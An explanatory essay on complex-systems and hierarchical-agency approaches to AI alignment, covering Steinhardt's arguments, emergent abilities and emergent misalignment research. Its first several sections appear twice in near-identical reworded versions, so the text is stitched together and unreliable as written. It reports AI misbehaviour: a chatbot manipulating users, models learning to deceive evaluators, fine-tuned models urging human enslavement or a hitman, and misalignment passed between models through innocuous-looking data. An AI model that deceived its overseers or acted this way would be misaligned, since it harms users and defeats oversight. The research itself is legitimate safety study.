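# Complex systems and hierarchical agency in AI alignment

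## The single-agent picture of alignment and the proposals to widen it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Most of this work starts from a simplified case with one principal, one AI system and one objective. The principal is the person or group whose goals the system should serve, such as a user who asks for a travel plan or a company that trains a model. Since about 2022, some researchers have argued that this case leaves out too much and have proposed two ways to widen it. One is to treat neural networks, populations of AI agents and the institutions around them as complex systems, a class that also includes ant colonies, economies and brains. The other is to look for a theory of agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of departments and a department of people.

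### One principal, one system, one objective

The usual idealisation of an agent is the expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent ranks outcomes by one numerical function, its utility function, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Write P(o | a) for the probability that outcome o follows action a, and U(o) for the utility of that outcome. The agent then picks the action a for which

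EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

is largest, where the sum runs over all outcomes.

A delivery robot can take one of two roads. The short road gets it there on time (utility 10) but is blocked one day in five, and then the robot gets stuck (utility 0). The long road always gets it there late (utility 7). The short road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 7, so the robot takes it. If the owner decides that getting stuck is worse and sets its utility to −10, the short road's expected utility drops to 6 and the robot takes the long road. The choice depends only on the probabilities and the utilities. The formula doesn't include habit or disagreement between parts of the robot.

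In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to treat this model as more than one among many. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses its preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem allows a researcher to reason about a future AI system without knowing how anyone will build it, provided that the system is competent enough to have such preferences, but it does not show that real systems have them.

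Alignment becomes a well-defined problem in these terms. The principal and the machine each have a utility function, and researchers can ask how to give the machine the principal's function, what happens if the copy is slightly wrong, and whether a machine with the wrong function would let anyone correct it.

The single-agent picture also rested on a forecast, which Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, described to Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). The forecast was that one laboratory would build the first really powerful AI, and that this system would be so far ahead that it could either tell everyone how to solve the remaining problems or make everyone follow it. Rival firms, rival AIs and politics would then matter little, so researchers could mostly ignore them. Kulveit doubts that AI development is on this path.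 He expects something more like an ecosystem, in which humans, AIs and mixtures of the two each hold some real power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, defended the narrow focus on other grounds when he replied to the Prague group's founding announcement in 2022. He argued that the problem between the developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than the problem between any other parties with different goals. He granted that someone in a laboratory might sell its code to a rival state, and that governments have little idea what is going on. But he thought neither problem has anything in common with the technical work of building a general AI that does not destroy the world. Someone who agrees with him can accept that the rest of the world is complex and still work only on aligning a single AI with a single principal.

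The single-agent picture misses faults that appear only when an assistant deals with another agent that has a different principal. In one toy model from Kulveit's group, a car buyer and a dealer each delegate the haggling to an AI assistant. The dealer's bot says that this is an amazing deal which the buyer will regret passing up. The buyer does not want an assistant that obeys the dealer's bot. Yet developers train assistants to be helpful and to follow instructions, and tests with a single user would show only the benefits of that training.

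Another gap concerns the principal's own desires. Kulveit told Filan that he wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and also to drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and that he sometimes thinks of these desires as separate parts of himself. If a person's parts conflict, there may be no single U for the machine to copy, in which case even alignment between one human and one AI is unclear in principle.

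### Complicated, disordered and complex

"Complex" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Dan Hendrycks gives a working definition of a complex system as one with many interconnected components that together show emergent features, meaning behaviour of the whole that nobody can in practice derive by studying the components in isolation.

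A mechanical watch doesn't meet this definition, however many parts it has, and is merely complicated. Each wheel acts on the next in a fixed order, so a watchmaker who understands every piece and its place understands the watch. Hendrycks makes the same point with a bicycle. The pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the wheel, so anyone who knows the pedalling rate can calculate the speed. They can also calculate how fast to pedal to reach the speed they want, so someone who can predict a mechanism of this kind can also control it.

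The watchmaker's method doesn't work on a gas in a box, because the gas holds something like 10²³ particles, but statistics does. Pressure and temperature correspond to averages over the motions of the particles, so a physicist can work out how much the pressure will rise with the temperature without knowing anything about any one particle. Temperature is emergent, because no single molecule has one. But the gas fails the second half of the definition, because averaging over the parts recovers the property of the whole.

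Averaging works on the gas because its particles are nearly independent of each other. Suppose that n parts each vary with variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρσ².

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is why a box of gas has a practically exact pressure. If ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of σ², no matter how many parts there are. So even correlation, a mild form of dependence, is enough to make the method fail.

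The parts of a complex system depend on each other too much for averages to describe the system well, and unlike the parts of a watch, they don't interact in a fixed sequence that an analyst could trace. Hendrycks's main example is an ant colony, whose behavior an observer would not expect from watching a single ant. A hundred army ants placed on the ground walk in circles until they starve or die of exhaustion, but tens of thousands of them select nest sites, lay trails and link their bodies into bridges. Colonies return to food sources after months or years, although a single ant remembers things for a few days at most.

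An ant colony is also a complex *adaptive* system, whose many interacting parts adjust to each other and to their surroundings over time. When a large food source turns up, more workers go foraging, though no ant gives the order. Adaptation makes a system harder to control in a way that intricacy alone does not, because the parts also adjust to outside interventions.

Much of this behaviour comes from feedback loops, which are chains of influence in which an effect returns to change its own cause. Some loops damp a change, as when honeybees collect water. A bee returning with water has to find another bee to take it, and if too many foragers have brought water, she waits a long time and is less likely to dance to recruit others, so the number of bees out for water steadies. Other loops amplify a change. A rich investor earns a larger return and reinvests it, which turns a small head start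 into a big one.

Feedback can put long-range prediction out of reach even when the rule is simple and fully known. Hendrycks uses the logistic map, a standard model of a population with limited food:

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n as a fraction of the most the environment can support, and r is the growth rate. The population grows when it is small and has plenty of food, and shrinks when it is crowded. At r = 3.2, populations that start at 0.400 and 0.401 settle into the same regular alternation between a high value and a low one. At r = 3.8, the same two populations are at about 0.39 and 0.24 after ten generations, so a measurement error of one part in four hundred has grown into a difference of more than a third. This system isn't complex in Hendrycks's sense, since it has one variable and one line of algebra. A system with thousands of such loops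 has this sensitivity to small errors in addition to its other problems.

Hendrycks acknowledges that scientists in the field have no standard definition of complexity. He also allows that complexity can lie in our understanding of a system rather than in the system itself. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials below a critical temperature, once looked like an intractable product of vast numbers of interacting electrons. It became conceptually simple when physicists found that they could explain it by taking pairs of electrons as the basic unit.

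I think this concession is right, but it has a price for anyone who wants to argue from complexity.

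## The single-agent picture of alignment and the proposals to widen it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Most of this work starts from a simplified case with one principal, one AI system and one objective. The principal is the person or group whose goals the system should serve, such as a user who asks for a travel plan or a company that trains a model. Since about 2022, several researchers have argued that this case leaves out too much and proposed two ways to widen it. One is to treat neural networks, populations of AI agents and the institutions around them as complex systems, a class that includes ant colonies, economies and brains. The other is to look for a theory of agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of departments and a department of people.

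### One principal, one system, one objective

The usual idealisation of an agent is the expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent ranks outcomes by one numerical function, its utility function, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Write P(o | a) for the probability that outcome o follows action a, and U(o) for the utility of that outcome. The agent then picks the action a for which

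EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

is largest, where the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two roads. The short road gets it there on time (utility 10), except that roadworks leave it stuck one day in five (utility 0). The long road always gets it there late (utility 7). The short road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot takes it. If the owner decides that getting stuck is worse than that and lowers its utility to −10, the short road's expected utility drops to 6 and the robot takes the long road. The choice depends only on the probabilities and the utilities. The formula has no term for habit or for disagreement between parts of the robot.

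In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to take this model seriously. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses its preference between them. They proved that such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem allows a researcher to reason about a future AI system without knowing how it will be built, provided that its preferences meet these conditions, but it does not show that the preferences of real systems do.

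Alignment becomes a precise problem in these terms. The principal and the machine each have a function U, and the researcher can ask how to copy the principal's function into the machine, what happens when the copy is slightly wrong, and whether a machine with the wrong function would let anyone correct it.

A forecast also lay behind the single-agent picture. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, described it to Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). In this forecast, one laboratory builds the first really powerful AI, and that system is so far ahead that it can either tell everyone how to solve the remaining problems or make everyone follow it. If so, a researcher loses little by ignoring rival firms, rival AIs and politics. Kulveit doubts that AI development is on this path. He expects something more like an ecosystem,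 in which humans, AIs and mixtures of the two each hold some real power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, gave a different defense of the narrow focus when he replied to the Prague group's founding announcement in 2022. He argued that the problem between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than the problem between any other parties with different goals. He granted that someone at a lab might sell its code to a rival state, and that governments have little idea what is going on. But he thought that dealing with such problems takes none of the skills needed to build a general AI that does not destroy the world. Someone who agrees with him can accept that the rest of the world is complicated and still spend a whole career on aligning a single AI with a single principal.

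The single-agent picture misses a fault in training assistants to be helpful and to follow instructions, which appears once a second agent, with a different principal, joins the conversation. In one toy model from Kulveit's group, a car buyer and a dealer each delegate the haggling to an AI assistant. The dealer's assistant says that this is an amazing deal which the buyer will regret passing up, and the buyer does not want their own assistant to obey it. In tests with a single user, the same training may look purely beneficial.

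The single-agent picture also leaves out divisions within the principal. Kulveit told Filan that he wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and also to drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and that he sometimes thinks of himself as made up of parts with different desires. If a person's parts want different things, there may be no single U for the machine to copy, which would make even the case of one human and one AI unclear in principle.

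### Complicated, disordered and complex

The word "complex" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Dan Hendrycks gives a working definition in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). A complex system has many interconnected components that together show emergent features, meaning features of the whole that nobody can in practice derive by studying the components in isolation.

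A mechanical watch is merely complicated and doesn't meet this definition, however many parts it has. Each wheel acts on the next in a fixed order, so a watchmaker who understands every piece and its place understands the watch. Hendrycks makes the same point with a bicycle. The pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the wheel, so anyone who knows the pedalling rate can calculate the speed. Someone who can predict how a mechanism of this kind behaves can also control it, for example by working out how fast to pedal to reach the speed they want.

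The watchmaker's method fails for a gas in a box because there are too many particles, something like 10²³, but statistics can handle them. Pressure and temperature correspond to averages over the motions of the particles, and a physicist can work out how much the pressure will rise with the temperature without knowing anything about any one particle. Temperature is emergent, because no single molecule has one, but the gas doesn't meet the second half of the definition, because averaging over the parts recovers the property of the whole.

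Averaging works on the gas because its particles are nearly independent of each other. Suppose that n parts each vary with variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρσ².

If ρ is zero, the variance approaches zero as n grows, which is why a box of gas has, for practical purposes, an exact pressure. If ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of σ², no matter how many parts there are, so the method fails even under correlation, a mild form of dependence.

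The parts of a complex system depend on each other too much for averages to describe the system well, and they don't interact in a fixed sequence that an analyst could trace, as the parts of a watch do. Hendrycks's main example is an ant colony, whose behavior an observer would not expect from watching one ant. A hundred army ants placed on the ground walk in circles until they starve or die of exhaustion, but colonies of tens of thousands or more select nest sites, lay trails and bridge gaps with chains of their own bodies. Some colonies return to food sources after months or years, although a single ant's memory lasts a few days at most.

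An ant colony is also a complex *adaptive* system, one in which many interacting parts adjust to each other and to their surroundings over time. When a large food source turns up, more workers go foraging without any ant directing them. Adaptation makes control harder in a way that intricacy alone does not, because the parts also adjust to attempts to control them.

Much of this behaviour comes from feedback loops, in which an effect changes its own cause. Some loops damp a change. A honeybee returning with water has to find another bee to take it. If too many foragers have brought water, she waits a long time and is less likely to dance to recruit others, so the number of bees collecting water steadies. Other loops amplify a change, as when a richer investor earns a larger return and reinvests it, turning a small head start into a big one.

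Feedback can put long-range prediction out of reach even when the rule is simple and fully known. Hendrycks uses the logistic map, a standard model of a population with limited food:

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n as a fraction of the most the environment can support, and r is the growth rate. The population grows when it is small and has plenty of food, and shrinks when it is crowded. At r = 3.2, populations that start at 0.400 and 0.401 settle into the same regular alternation between a high value and a low one. At r = 3.8, the same two populations are at about 0.39 and 0.24 after only ten generations, so a measuring error of one part in four hundred has become a difference of more than a third. The map has only one variable and one line of algebra, so it is not itself a complex system. A system with thousands of such feedback loops may be just as sensitive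 to small errors, in addition to its other problems.

Hendrycks admits that scientists who study complexity share no standard definition of it. He also allows that complexity can lie in our understanding of a system rather than in the system itself. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials below a critical temperature, once looked like a complex product of interacting electrons. It became conceptually simple when physicists found they could explain it by treating pairs of electrons as the basic unit.

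That concession is reasonable, but it weakens arguments from complexity. If "complex" partly means that nobody can yet derive the whole from its parts, then calling a neural network complex states a difficulty without explaining it. These arguments need independent evidence, such as traced feedback loops or measured dependence between parts.

### Two different claims

People who take the complex-systems view expect that tests of one model on its own will be a poor guide to what many connected models do, and that a fix in one place will often have effects elsewhere.

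The hierarchical-agency view is about what an agent is. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit considers systems where an observer can usefully describe at least two levels, the whole and its parts, as agents. He calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents, and the standard example is a corporation and its employees. His "bold claim" is that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for such systems, and that this gap is critical.

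A person can accept either view without the other. The weather is a complex system, and forecasters don't need to attribute goals to it, so someone can believe that AI markets will be as hard to predict as storms while thinking that talk of superagents is loose metaphor. Conversely, suppose a firm has two partners who follow a short written contract to the letter. It may be sensible to say that the firm wants to win a client and that each partner wants something slightly different. The firm is then an agent made of agents, yet anybody who has read the contract can predict what it will do.

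Different discoveries would also count against each view. If researchers learned to predict a large network's behaviour from a catalogue of its components, the complex-systems view of networks would be much less convincing, but that would not help settle whether a company is an agent. The views overlap when a system's emergent feature is something like a goal, as when an ant colony picks the better of two food sources.

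### How the proposals developed

The idea of a mind as a collection of smaller agents is old, and Marvin Minsky wrote a book about it, *The Society of Mind*, in 1986. Within AI safety, the Prague group considered Eric Drexler's work on AI as a large set of specialised services to be among the closest to its own, along with Andrew Critch and David Krueger's "multi-multi" programme, which concerns many AI systems serving many people.

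The two proposals took their present form in 2022. That year, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that AI safety researchers should learn from the study of complex systems, and Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started their group at Charles University in Prague with hierarchical agency as one of its first three projects. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, who had hosted Hendrycks as a doctoral student in his laboratory, argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems and that standard engineering methods will not be enough to control them.

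In May 2024 Kulveit told Filan that his group split most of its time between theory and experiment. The theoretical work covered the mathematics of agents with limited reasoning power and a formalism for hierarchical agency that he called "a bit of a moonshot project". The experiments used the group's own software, InterLab, to have language models negotiate with each other or combine their preferences. He pointed out that outsiders can do such experiments cheaply, since they need only paid access to a model and not its weights, and he wished that dozens of groups would do them. *Hierarchical Agency*, published in November 2024, is a lightly edited conversation in which Kulveit explains the idea to Claude, Anthropic's language model. He used this format because several attempts at an ordinary introduction had stalled as drafts.

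Hendrycks's 2025 textbook has a chapter on complex systems, a term he applies to neural networks, AI companies and governments. In the same year Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI, proposed coalitional agency, which models an agent as a coalition of subagents held together by rules that each subagent has reason to accept. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began to test whether groups of AI agents can settle into behaviour that their members would not show alone.

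## Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable quantities called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes to reduce the network's errors. Jacob Steinhardt based his 2023 case for treating networks as complex adaptive systems on this process.

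### Steinhardt's argument

The argument starts from the claim that a network's parts adapt to each other. Even a network with two weights shows what this means. Suppose it turns an input x into the output w₁w₂x, and training tries to shrink the squared error (w₁w₂x − t)², where t is the right answer. Each training step then changes w₁ by an amount proportional to

(w₁w₂x − t) · w₂x.

The correction to w₁ depends on the current value of w₂. If w₂ is near zero, w₁ hardly changes, however wrong the output is. A large language model has billions of weights that adjust to each other in this way, so this premise is safe to assume.

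Steinhardt's next premise is that complex adaptive systems either resist control or respond to it unpredictably. For example, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract new drivers and congestion worsens. A central bank lowers interest rates to stimulate growth, but investors take bigger risks, and a bubble forms and bursts. Steinhardt attributes these failures to feedback loops, which make a system resist or overreact, and to emergence, which means that nobody can trace a failure to a single component. These examples illustrate the premise but do little to establish it. He credits GPT-4 with producing them, and he doesn't compare them with cases where control worked.

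Steinhardt then argues that reliability, modularity and redundancy, three pillars of engineering, don't remove the difficulty. A government can seek reliability by testing a message on many audiences and repeating it through every channel, but the repetition may itself set off a backlash. Modularity means separating parts so that trouble in one stays there, but the separate branches of the US government have adapted to each other over time and found ways to assert power beyond their original scope. Redundancy can even make things worse. Engineers install backups on purpose, but in a complex system backups arise unplanned and get in the way of anyone trying to change something, as when closing one street moves the traffic to the next. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes it harder to work out what any one part does. Steinhardt concludes that safety needs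 further measures, which he takes from experience with other complex systems.

The second premise is the weak one when applied to networks. Drivers react to a new road for as long as it is open, but a typical language model's weights stop changing when training ends, and after that the model responds only to the text it is given. So a network by itself can counteract its developers' efforts mainly during training, when the developers choose what is rewarded, an advantage that a central bank does not have over investors.

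### Emergent goals

Steinhardt worries most that a complex system can pursue goals that none of its parts has and nobody gave it. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules. A company's managers may launch a product, get promoted for it and then abandon it, regardless of the company's stated principles. Some goals recur across systems, especially self-preservation and growth. Evolution explains this in organisms, but bureaucracies also act to preserve themselves and expand. If a neural network acquired such goals, its developers could not remove them by restating the official objective or repairing one component.

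The word "goal" means very different things in these examples. Steinhardt observes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, society at times behaved as if it wanted to keep the reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) near 1. People relaxed when cases fell and took more care when cases rose, so many policies had surprisingly little effect. A damping feedback loop explains all of this. The loop frustrated policymakers, but it could not plan or acquire resources, which are the abilities that make a power-seeking AI dangerous.

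In 2023, Steinhardt had little evidence from neural networks themselves. It came mainly from Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to convince one user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Steinhardt acknowledged that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, but said he expected both to arise later.

### Neurons are not adaptive agents

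One objection to treating neural networks as complex adaptive systems is that artificial neurons don't respond to their surroundings in ways that tend to serve them, as ants, drivers, firms and bacteria do. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes on the result. Steinhardt raises this objection himself but considers the disanalogy only partial, for two reasons.

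One is that something more like an agent could form at a level between the neuron and the whole network. He compares this with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The compulsion acts like a goal, and patients produce rationalisations that protect it and sometimes resist treatment. He reads this as a subnetwork of the brain with agency and self-preservation, and infers that artificial networks may develop such things too. As an argument for mere possibility this works. But a brain goes on learning all its life, so a compulsion can strengthen each time the patient gives in to it. A subnetwork with frozen weights has no such opportunity. Researchers have found plenty of structure at intermediate levels of networks, including groups of components that jointly carry out a task, but carrying out a task is much less than protecting oneself. (Whether mathematics can describe a network as a set of subagents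 is a separate matter.)

His other reply is that a network doesn't operate alone. Users try out prompts until a chatbot does something new. If AI writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style may come to dominate and then enter the training data of later models. This reply is convincing, and the feedback loops are easy to trace, but the adaptive system it describes is the network together with its users and the internet, and the people supply most of the adaptation. That gives developers a good reason to study deployment, but it doesn't show that the inside of a network behaves like an ecosystem.

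### Circularity and repeated attempts

One reader who commented on Steinhardt's essay called its thesis weakly circular, because if "complex" partly means "hard to understand", it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Steinhardt defines complex systems only by their interacting parts, which adapt and change together, and not by how hard they are to understand. But the objection is partly right, because he also explains the difficulty of control by emergence, which comes close to restating what it should explain. His explanation by feedback loops isn't circular, since an observer can find a loop without first deciding whether the system is hard to control.

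The same commenter pointed out that nearly all the examples describe a single attempt, such as a city building one highway and failing. In practice, people try again and use the system's response to one attempt to improve the next. Engineers use this kind of feedback to confine hot plasma in a fusion reactor. The plasma is violently unstable and nobody can predict it far ahead, but a fast enough controller corrects each small deviation before it grows. Frequent correction can thus make up for poor prediction. AI developers are unusually well placed to use this approach because they can copy a network, return it to an earlier state and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with an economy.

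Repeated attempts help only if the feedback stays accurate, though. Repeated weak doses of antibiotics, for example, leave behind the resistant bacteria. Steinhardt fears that training could similarly teach a model to fool its evaluators while developers see its scores steadily improve. The commenter's objection is strong for failures that people can see and survive, but much weaker for deception.

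### Whether sudden abilities are real

Steinhardt also argued that emergence is commonplace in networks, because new kinds of behaviour often appear as they get larger. This claim was already in dispute, partly because the word has two meanings. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes emergence in the complex-systems sense, which deep learning involves almost by default, from the sense used in work on language models. In that work, an emergent ability is one that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones.

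Jason Wei and colleagues gave that second definition in 2022 and listed 137 such abilities. Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models' improvement at arithmetic looked smooth.

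Berti and colleagues doubt that this settles the question, because partial credit can hide a failure to add. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Wei's group had also found sharp jumps under partial credit, including in modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. In 2024, Du's group tested models of three sizes with two continuous measures, and the jumps remained. They also found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the model's general prediction error fell below a threshold, whatever the model's size. The jumps are therefore real, but less mysterious because a developer can monitor the prediction error.

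Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain the jumps differently in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums of 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights and the order of their data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. If that share goes from 40% to 60%, the typical model changes from a failure to a success, and a researcher who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump.

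The split also appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues reset its top layers in 80 different random ways, then continued training each copy on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method alone does not explain the split. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on addition because resetting the top layers only approximates training 80 models from scratch, which would take more compute.

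Random variation may also explain an apparently contrary result. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. If different models jump at different sizes, a curve fitted through all of them will still be smooth.

Researchers have begun to find out what happens inside a network during such a jump. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small language models of five sizes through training, with ten random seeds for each size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose suddenly, at a different time for each seed. The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the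 network draws on. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it recovered most of the missing performance. The researchers could therefore identify and manipulate a small set of components that caused the ability, even though it appeared suddenly and at an unpredictable time. This is evidence against the claim that emergence keeps anyone from tracing behaviour to components, at least for simple tasks in small models.

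The dispute has therefore narrowed since 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence doesn't depend on sudden jumps. They say a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description becomes enough to predict it. For example, engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because the classical world emerges from the quantum one. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict and control, which is nearly the opposite of how Steinhardt uses the term.

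The two uses are compatible, since a property may be hard to derive from the parts and still obey simple laws of its own, as the pressure of a gas does. But the case that networks are uncontrollable depends on their lacking a higher level with simple laws, since developers could work at such a level and leave the billions of weights alone. The evidence for such a level is mixed. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and formed an internal representation of the board, though other researchers claimed that this amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb. They also quote researchers at Anthropic who found that faithfully describing even a simple response from a language model seems to require an enormous causal diagram.

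### Emergent misalignment

A finding about fine-tuning is a harder test of the complex-systems view. Companies routinely fine-tune finished models by training them further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with a husband.

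Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. On the main set of eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. The fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. They caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

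In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the requests explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Since the insecure code was the same, the apparent intention behind it must have mattered. Betley and colleagues also saw broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model without the usual training to be a helpful assistant, so that training cannot be the only cause.

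The complex-systems view is consistent with this result but did not predict it. Steinhardt wrote that small changes to a complex system can have large or unexpected effects, and here a narrow change to a network had effects where nobody was looking. But he also wrote that complex systems often resist change and that redundancy makes them less responsive to interventions, so the view would have fitted equally well if the fine-tuned model had written bad code and stayed polite about everything else. A prediction would have specified which kinds of narrow training have broad effects, and nothing in the argument from ecosystems and traffic suggests that this would depend on the stated reason for a request. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers write that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted this type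 of behaviour.

The result gives even less support to the idea of emergent goals. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike the behaviour of a bureaucracy that works to expand.

Later work suggests that a fairly simple internal change causes much of the effect. One group that Betley and colleagues cite found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, and unrelated questions then trigger it. This is organisation at an intermediate level, as Steinhardt expected, though it is more like a mood than a subagent.

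Developers can try to control a network directly through *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. They then steered it towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the original model. Two versions of the method lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, and both made the model more honest on a separate test than it had been before the fine-tuning. This is useful control over a network with 70 billion weights, but more than half of the misalignment remained.

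Researchers are also getting better at predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If developers could do this reliably, they would know before training where to look for side effects.

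### Steinhardt's recommendations and later evidence

Steinhardt advises developers to replace gradual incentives with sharp ones. A low dose of antibiotics lets the hardier bacteria survive and evolve, while a full dose is more than enough to kill them. Likewise, a model that starts with careless evaluators can learn small deceptions and refine them as the evaluators improve. If oversight is strict from the start, every successful deception requires a big departure from what the model already does, so training may never find one. The reasoning is sound if strict oversight is available, but another commenter objected that such oversight is impossible once a model is much more capable than the people who check it.

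He also recommends growing large safe systems out of small safe ones. He doesn't expect fine-tuning to fix a model that comes out of its initial training with harmful goals, so he thinks developers should build in good behaviour, such as accepting shutdown, from the start. He suggests waiting until fine-tuning to introduce outside tools, because a model that acts on the world early may acquire goals about it early.

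Emergent misalignment complicates this advice in two ways. First, the effect was almost absent in weak models and strong in GPT-4.1, so a developer who had shown that a small model was safe against it would have learned little about the large one. Second, Betley and colleagues report that further fine-tuning on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field. This doesn't refute Steinhardt, because he was writing about goals that form in the initial training, and these models had behaved well until a recent fine-tuning. Other results favour him. Models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, which suggests that earlier good behaviour gives some protection.

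His warning against positive feedback loops mainly concerns AI systems that improve themselves or whose goals shift quickly. Betley and colleagues in effect ran one step of such a loop. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The new model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, so a careful filter might have caught some of them. Still, bad behaviour passed from one model to another through data that looks harmless at a glance, and a developer who trains each model on the output of the last could repeat that step many times.

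Steinhardt would also like models to have limited aims. Just as financial rules cap the risk a bank can take on, developers could train a model to stop pursuing each of many different goals past a certain point, in the hope that it learns restraint in general. Emergent misalignment makes that hope more reasonable, since it shows that what a model learns from a narrow task can generalize very widely. It also shows the risk, because nobody had meant to teach the behavior that spread.

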